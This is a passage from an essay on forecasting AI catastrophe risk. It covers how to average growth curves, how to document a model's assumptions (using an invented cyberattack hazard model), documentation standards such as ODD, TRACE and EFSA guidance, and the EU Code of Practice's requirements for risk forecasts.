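| Curve | Weight | Capability after 5 years | Cumulative hazard | Catastrophe probability |
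|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 | 45% | 506 | 0.06 | 6% |
| Exponential | 45% | 1,024 | 0.09 | 8% |
| Hyperbolic, exponent of 1.1 | 10% | 135,000 | 3.99 | 98% |
| Weighted average | | 14,200 | 0.47 | 16% |

The average capability does not describe any of the three futures. The hyperbolic curve has a tenth of the weight but supplies 95 percent of the average. After 87 months that curve becomes infinite, and so does the average, however small a weight the modeller gave the curve.

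Averaging cumulative hazards has a milder version of the same fault. A hazard of 0.47 would imply a 37 percent chance of catastrophe, more than twice the correct 16 percent. The modeller has to convert each hazard into a probability first and average afterwards:

P = w₁(1 − e^(−H₁)) + w₂(1 − e^(−H₂)) + w₃(1 − e^(−H₃))

Here each w is a weight. A probability cannot exceed 100 percent, so a curve with a 10 percent weight can add at most 10 percentage points to the total. The hyperbolic curve still provides 60 percent of the total, and once its own probability is close to 100 percent, the total mostly reflects its weight. The example's total would be 48 percent if the hyperbolic curve had the 45 percent weight that Lifland gave super-exponential growth in AI 2027 and the other curves shared the rest equally. It would be 89 percent with the roughly 90 percent weight he has given super-exponential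 growth since.

Average dates have the opposite problem, because the slowest curve affects them most. The hyperbolic curve reaches a capability of 10,000 after 52 months and the exponential after 80, but the logistic never reaches it, so the average date is undefined. The median is still 80 months. Forecasters therefore have good reason to publish medians and the probability of an event by a given year.

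The weights should change as evidence comes in. Five years without a catastrophe would cut the hyperbolic curve's weight from 10 percent to 0.2 percent, because survival for that long is so unlikely under that curve. Capability data can change the weights sooner and more safely. After four years, the hyperbolic curve is already about 13 times as high as the exponential, a gap of nearly four doublings, while the probability of catastrophe it implies is still only about 13 percent.

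## Recording a model's assumptions so that others can check them

People outside a modelling team can replace an equation or change a weight only if the team has written down what is in the model. For example, a team might claim that a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a month, doubling every six months, gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe within three years. A reader can redo the arithmetic, but doesn't know what counts as a catastrophe, where the 0.1 percent came from, why the hazard should keep doubling, or whether the team tried other curves first.

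### A checklist and a filled-in record

To judge or rerun a model of growing risk, a reader needs:

- the outcome, the period, and any condition such as "no pause in development"
- each equation, with the reason for its form and an alternative the modeller rejected
- each number, marked as measured, judged, assumed or fitted
- the range of dates or capability over which the modeller expects the form to hold
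- sensitivity results, including at least one change of form
- the code and data
- a dated list of changes, with the effect of each on the answer

A measured number comes from data that others could collect again. A judged number is an estimate from people the modeller can identify, and an assumed number is the modeller's own choice, often made for convenience. A fitted number is set so that the model reproduces a chosen target. Gan's papers separate their inputs in roughly this way, which makes their weak points easy to find.

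The record below is for an invented model of AI-enabled cyberattacks, in which the hazard rate rises with the time horizon of AI systems on hacking tasks.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | One AI-enabled cyberattack causing over $100 billion in damage, January 2027 to December 2029, with no new regulation. Result: 42% |
| Equation | Hazard rate after t months = λ₀ × 2^(αt/D), because a longer horizon puts more attacks within reach |
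| Rejected alternative | Hazard levels off after 18 months. Result: 19%. Rejected because no data suggest a ceiling |
| Starting hazard, λ₀ = 0.1% a month | Judged: median of five security researchers, whose answers ran from 0.02% to 0.4% |
| Doubling time of the horizon, D = 6 months | Measured: test results from 2024 to 2026 |
| Exponent, α = 1 | Assumed: hazard is proportional to the horizon |
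| Valid range | 36 months. Withdraw the model if D leaves the range of 4 to 9 months |
| Sensitivity | λ₀ from 0.02% to 0.4%: 10% to 89%. α from 0.5 to 1.5: 11% to 95%. Both together: 2% to over 99.9% |
| Files and changes | Code and test results in a public folder. Version 1.1, 1 December 2026: D cut from 8 months to 6, which raised the result from 22% to 42% |

The 42 percent estimate looks much weaker when shown with its inputs. The doubling time is measured, but it describes capability, and converting it to a growth rate for danger requires the exponent α, which isn't based on any data. Changing α shifts the estimate about as much as the experts' disagreement does. Because both are uncertain, the model can't guide a decision that depends on whether the risk is 20 or 40 percent.

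None of these numbers is fitted, so the 42 percent is a result of the model and not a target.

The NUSAP notation, which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz set out in 1990, describes a number's quality in more detail than a single word can. It has five entries: numeral, unit, spread, assessment (how reliable the number is) and pedigree (how people arrived at it). For the starting hazard, the entries would be 0.1, percent per month, 0.02 to 0.4, low reliability, and a single round of answers from five people.

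### Standards in other fields

Ecologists had the same problem with agent-based models, which simulate many individuals, such as fish or households, each following rules. Early descriptions were often too incomplete for anyone else to rebuild the model. The ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details) specifies what a description must contain and in what order. It has seven parts: purpose and patterns; entities, variables and scales; the order of events; design concepts; starting values; input data; and submodels. *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) argues that most of the protocol would suit any simulation model.

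ODD requires modellers to state a specific purpose, which would help with AI risk models in particular. Grimm and colleagues don't accept "explore" or "study" as a purpose, because readers can't judge whether a model has achieved it. A modeller who gives the purpose as "to illustrate a trade-off" also warns readers not to quote the output as a forecast.

The other is a list of patterns, which are observations that show whether the model is realistic enough for its purpose. An AI risk model cannot be tested against past catastrophes, but its capability curve can be checked against past time horizons. AI 2027 was published without this check. The protocol's motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". This is relevant to AI 2027 too, because its code calculated the AI speed-up differently from the intended formula.

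ODD mainly describes the model itself. Its companion standard, TRACE, is a framework for documenting a model's rationale, design and testing (Meli, Grimm and colleagues, *Towards better modelling and decision support*, 2014). A TRACE document for a model of gene regulation, begun in OpenWetWare's *Dahlquist:TRACE Documentation* (2016), has an opening statement that it will provide evidence that the team designed the model thoughtfully, programmed it correctly, tested it thoroughly, understood it and used it for its intended purpose.

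Modellers forget many of their assumptions by the time they publish, so *Keeping modelling notebooks with TRACE* recommends a running notebook like a laboratory scientist's. In curve fitting, a notebook would record the curves the modeller tried and dropped. Someone who tries 20 curves and publishes the best has much weaker evidence than someone who tried only one, even if the published fit is identical. A dated entry can also show that a modeller chose the test before seeing the results, as Epoch AI did with its six-month forecast error.

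Sensitivity auditing, developed by the statistician Andrea Saltelli and colleagues, starts from ordinary sensitivity analysis. In their manifesto *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020) call on modellers to vary everything uncertain at the same time, including the mathematical relationships. AI risk models usually fall short of this, and even Gan's unusually thorough checks keep the exponential hazard.

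Auditors also look for unstated assumptions and ask who chose the model's question, who benefits from the answer and whom the modellers left out. *Sensitivity auditing*, by Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, turns this approach into a practical checklist for models that inform decisions. An auditor of an AI risk model might examine the split between state and step hazard. A developer who wants to move fast could assume that most of the danger is state hazard, and the model would then show that speed lowers total risk. The equations would be correct, and an ordinary sensitivity test that varied the split only within a narrow range would not reveal the problem.

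The audit is partly for people who use models without building them. *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* points out that modellers have many ways to test whether a model is realistic, while users mostly have to rely on whether it seems plausible and trustworthy.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the EU, requires uncertainty analysis in all its assessments. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) defines uncertainty analysis as identifying the limits of scientific knowledge and working out their implications for the conclusions. Each assessment must state the sources of uncertainty, whatever their type, and how they affect the conclusion.

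AI risk papers often list caveats, such as "experts disagree about the starting hazard", without working out how far each one could move the answer. In the sample record, the answer ranges from 10 to 89 percent depending on the starting hazard. A reader who sees only the caveat could easily assume it moves the answer by a few percentage points.

### What the EU Code asks developers to record

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to an official standard for documenting AI risk models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security.

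In that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out three duties that are directly relevant to models of how risk grows.

The first is a forecast. For each major risk, developers define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that their model has not reached. They estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and developers must justify it, including its "underlying assumptions and uncertainties". In effect, this requires a growth curve for capability.

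Developers must also base their risk modelling on written scenarios and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a score such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of a number, but nobody can convert such a score into a hazard rate.

Before releasing a model, developers must send the EU's AI Office a report with the results of the risk modelling and a justification for accepting the risk. The report has to include the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which is close to the "valid range" line in the sample record. Developers also keep a document describing their overall safety framework, with a version number, a date and an explanation for every update.

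The Code's measures on risk modelling and estimation don't mention equations, rejected alternatives or sensitivity tests. The report must contain "any information relevant to understanding" the results. A developer could reasonably read that as covering all three, but could also read it more narrowly. Developers must also include a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar past assessments have been. Doing this properly would mean checking old forecasts against what happened, which few people in this field do.

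*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the research group GovAI, warns that developers also use different methods, baselines and formats when they report on biological risk, which makes their evaluations hard to compare. Forecasts are hard to compare too, because each company defines its own tiers. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories has discussed combining companies' forecasts into one for the whole industry. But if one company predicts when AI will help novices copy a known pathogen, and another predicts when it will help experts design a new one, the average of their dates doesn't predict either event.

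Templates could make the records more uniform. A sample safety framework from METR (2025) has a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers, and the November 2025 version has sections for record keeping and a changelog. METR doesn't consider the November version state of the art, so it is better as a starting point than as a standard.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office also needs to know about developers' judgement calls, such as when to stop testing. Developers don't have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The line for a rejected alternative similarly shows readers that somebody chose the equation.

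The AI Office can now demand more detail. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and that it sent its first formal requests for information late that month. Some concerned safety, security and the monitoring of models after release. In future, the Office could request the equations and code behind a tier forecast.

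### Unread documents, false precision and secrecy

Complete records can be too long for anyone to read. Grimm and colleagues say that ODD descriptions typically take 5 to 10 pages, and more than 30 for the most complex models. These descriptions often appear in supplements to journal articles, which reviewers read less carefully. Schmolke, Thorbek and colleagues reviewed the literature on ecological models and found that modellers widely ignored even well-known good practice, possibly because they had little incentive to follow it and decision-makers were not involved.

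A short summary solves part of the problem of length. *Summary ODD* (Grimm, 2020) advises modellers to write the full description first, ideally have others read it, and only then condense it. EFSA's *Uncertainty Analysis Guidance* deals with length by scaling the work to the problem and the time available, while EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis* suggests giving uncertainty its own section in the table of contents. Most hazard models also need less space than an agent-based model, because a few equations describe them completely.

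Only a few people need to read the full version. A handful of outsiders who read the AI 2027 code found errors that moved its forecast by years. But someone does have to read it. In a statement published with the Code and included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following frontier AI developments. They asked for a dedicated foresight unit. Without one, developers could submit tier forecasts for years before anyone compared them with what happened.

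A more serious objection is that precise numbers give guesses an authority they don't deserve. The economist John Kay has criticised Britain's standard transport model for requiring the annual percentage change in car occupancy up to 2036, which nobody could know. A hazard rate for AI takeover is even harder to know. Detailed documentation can make this worse, because a guess looks more scientific in a table of parameters.

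An estimate given in words is still a guess, and the words can hide disagreement. Two developers could both call a risk "moderate" when one means 0.1 percent a year and the other 5 percent, and neither they nor the regulator would notice. Numbers would make the difference visible, so a modeller does better to keep them but round them, print the range beside the result, and keep the marks attached wherever the number appears. If the range covers almost everything from 0 to 100 percent, as in the sample record, the modeller should report the range before the 42 percent figure.

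Such a model can still be informative about the relative effect of a safety measure. In every version of the sample model, a measure that halves the hazard rate also halves the cumulative hazard. The reduction in the probability of catastrophe is much less certain. It is 18 percentage points in the central case. With the lowest inputs it is about one point, because there is little risk to remove. With the highest it is less than one point, because half the hazard still makes catastrophe nearly certain.

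A journalist or politician can still quote the 42 percent alone. Sometimes people should stop using a model once they have seen all its assumptions. When analysts listed 30 calculation steps and assumptions behind an estimate of the cost of a nuclear accident, the stakeholders rejected the model as a policy tool.

Secrecy is a harder constraint, because some details would help attackers. Suppose a modeller divides a biological attack into six steps and estimates the chance of success at each. Publishing all six estimates would show attackers which step most needs work. The modeller can instead publish the overall success rate, along with the equations, the marks and the sensitivity results. Outsiders could then rerun the model with other values, but they couldn't check how the modeller arrived at the published rate.

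Readers can't check a withheld number, so someone with access has to check it for them. Under the Code, the AI Office receives an unredacted copy of each developer's safety framework, and independent reviewers could receive unredacted copies of risk models built outside the companies. The public version should state who checked each withheld number and why it is secret. Protecting people from an attack is a good reason to withhold the success rate of a laboratory step, but it doesn't justify withholding a growth rate or an assumed exponent.
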